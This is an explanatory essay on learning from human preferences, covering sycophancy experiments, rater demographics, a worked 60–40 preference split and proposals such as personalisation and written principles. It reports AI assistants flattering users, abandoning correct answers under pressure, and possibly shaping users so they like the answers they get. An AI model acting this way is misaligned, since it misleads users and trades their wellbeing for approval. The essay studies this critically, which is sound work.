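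People also seem to like roughly the amount of agreement that assistants already give, so two findings that appear to conflict are more compatible than they look. Cheng's participants preferred endorsement to criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of one model and found both patterns. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. But when 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four, they rated the accurate version lower than the ordinary one, by 0.78 points out of five for respect and 0.64 for satisfaction. They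 rated the two sycophantic versions about the same as the ordinary one.

The accurate version didn't change people's opinions more often. In a second study, of 198 people writing emails, the finished emails were about equally good with all four versions. Naveed and Fain note that the versions differed in tone as well as agreement, so people may have disliked how the accurate one disagreed. They also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so nobody in the experiment chose a wrong answer over a right one.

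Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 participants for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. By the end of one study, which lasted three weeks, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the sycophantic assistant as from close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Given a choice of styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

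### Who the raters are

If people's judgements define the goal, it matters whose judgements they are. InstructGPT's contractors spoke English and lived mostly in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about three quarters were under 35 and nearly 90% had a degree. The people who use ChatGPT's feedback buttons are a different group and, like Cobot's users, are self-selected.

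The PRISM dataset, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, records who gave each judgement. It covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, who rated answers in about 8,000 English conversations with 21 language models. The ranking of the models depended partly on which participants the researchers included. Older participants were more likely to ask about elections and travel, and younger ones about relationships and job hunting. A dataset collected from one group therefore differs from one collected from another in both its judgements and the questions it covers.

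Disagreements that come from mistakes look the same in preference data as disagreements in which nobody is wrong. In one PRISM example that Liu, Shi and Sun reproduce, a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model named Jacob Zuma, who had left office, and the other correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa. The user preferred the second answer, and anyone who chose the first would have been wrong. But when two people disagree about how blunt advice should be, neither has made a mistake.

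An agreement rate doesn't show how disagreement is spread across comparisons. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons. That could mean that the labellers split about 84 to 16 on every pair of answers, or that they were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest.

### A 60–40 split

Suppose 60% of raters always prefer blunt advice and 40% always prefer gentle advice. A standard reward model pools their answers and learns that people choose blunt advice 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the blunt answer's reward is then higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the starting model gives each kind of answer half the time, training with the usual penalty β for drifting has these results:

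| Penalty strength β | Share of blunt answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

At the weakest penalty, 40% of people get the style they dislike almost every time, up from half the time before training. A developer comparing the new model with the starting model would still see a modest improvement, with the new one winning about 55% of the time, counting ties as half.

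The reward model would have learned the same thing if every rater had chosen blunt advice 60% of the time. In that case, one blunt policy would suit everybody fairly well. To tell the two situations apart, the developer has to know which answers came from the same person.

Comparisons also leave out how strongly people prefer one answer to another. If blunt advice is worth 1 point more than gentle advice to each person in a 60% majority and 3 points less to each person in the 40% minority, the majority prefers blunt advice. But assuming that points mean the same for everyone, switching everyone to blunt advice makes people worse off on average, by 0.6 points (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6).

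With three or more answers, a group may have no consistent preference. If three equal groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair instead of the actual two-to-one split. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that the problem is general, because no rule for combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable fairness conditions in every case.

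### Methods that assume a stable objective

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, argue that there is a more basic problem than how to combine people's preferences. Reinforcement learning took much of its mathematics from control theory, where engineers solve problems such as moving a machine with as little energy as possible. Such a problem has a measurable quantity to minimize, and the same action in the same situation always adds the same amount to it. The best solution is well defined even if it is hard to find.

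Human preferences may have none of these properties. They change over time and depend on how the options appear on screen, and perhaps on how many examples the rater has already judged. A person may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem lets researchers represent preferences as a single numerical score only if the preferences meet certain consistency conditions. Lambert and colleagues doubt that people's judgements of language-model answers meet them. Developers still fit one score and maximise it with tools designed for stable objectives.

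They add that developers usually judge a reward model by how well the assistant trained on it performs. They recommend that developers release reward models so that outsiders can test them, for example by looking for harmful text that gets a high score.

The paper makes a historical and conceptual argument, without experiments to show how much damage unstable preferences do. Language model training usually treats a whole answer as one action, so it doesn't need the inherited assumption that the world responds to actions in a stable way. It still needs a stable reward, which the people who rated the virtual dog didn't provide, since their opinion of the same step depended on what the dog had done before. For most questions about facts or code, however, a rater's preferences probably change too little to matter.

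### Preferences as the target of alignment

Even perfectly stable preferences might be the wrong target, partly because what people choose doesn't establish what they ought to have. Philosophers trace this gap between "is" and "ought" to David Hume. For example, a person may choose a flattering answer and be worse off for it.

People also have preferences about their preferences, as the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1984. Someone may enjoy hearing that she was right in a quarrel and also wish that she cared more about the truth. Her thumbs-up records only the enjoyment. Research on assistants offers some evidence of this conflict. In an international survey by Coelho and Hale, which Naveed and Fain cite, respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when asked what they wanted from AI. Yet Naveed and Fain's own participants gave the most truthful version the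 lowest marks for respect and satisfaction.

A decision may also change the preferences of the person who makes it, a problem the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has examined. It is then unclear whether to judge the decision by the old preferences or the new ones. This matters for assistants because a system that learns from approval can raise its score by giving better answers or by changing users so that they like the answers it already gives. Ibrahim's three-week study makes the second possibility more plausible, since people's satisfaction with human contact fell while they came to rely more on the assistant.

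On this view, a person's approval is evidence that something is good for them, but doesn't make it good. One objection is that somebody else then has to decide what is good for users, and a company has no special authority to do so. A developer who overrides users' preference for gentle advice may be protecting them from flattery or just imposing its own taste.

### Personalised models, written principles and rough approximations

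Personalisation would deal with the 60–40 split by giving each group the style it prefers. One simple approach gives every rater a reliability, k, and multiplies the reward difference by it:

P(person prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(r₁ − r₂)))

A careful rater has a high k, and one who answers at random has a k of zero. Giving each rater a k helps with noise, but it still assumes that all raters share one reward. If that reward favours blunt advice, the model can fit the 40% only by giving them a negative k, which treats them as reliably wrong. Newer models instead learn a separate reward for each person or group, using information such as their background. Liu, Shi and Sun describe several of these models, but regard it as an open question whether to aim for an average reward, a group's, an individual's or a compromise. They also leave open when sparse and conflicting comparisons are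 enough to learn any of these rewards.

Torne and colleagues' robots let users set targets for qualities such as speed or carefulness, which makes them a small working example of adjustable preferences. After the rollback, OpenAI said that one default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users and promised a choice of personalities. Personalisation suits differences in taste well, but it may make sycophancy worse, because a user who likes being told she is right would get that from her model. OpenAI has seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make it more sycophantic in some cases, but has no evidence that memory generally does so.

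Another reply is to write down what the assistant should do instead of inferring it from people's choices. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* had a model judge answers by written principles. These are easier to inspect and argue about than a reward model, and OpenAI has said it is exploring ways to let the public influence ChatGPT's default behaviour. But OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, and the company still shipped the sycophantic update because no release test checked for the problem. The results were better in Naveed and Fain's experiment, where a written instruction alone raised accuracy under pressure by 22 percentage points and barely changed general knowledge. The instruction also lowered users' ratings, so a company that follows its principles may have to accept less approval from users.

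The most modest reply, and the one with the most evidence, is that approval is a workable first approximation of what serves users, which developers can correct where they know it fails. Training on preferences made InstructGPT more useful to its customers and, by most measures, more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made better decisions with a somewhat sycophantic assistant than without one. They also did not want a more sycophantic one, so demand may not push companies towards ever more flattery. But those results come mostly from tasks where people could use the facts they were given. The approximation is much less well tested for personal advice, where Cheng's and Ibrahim's participants preferred the assistant that may have served them worse.
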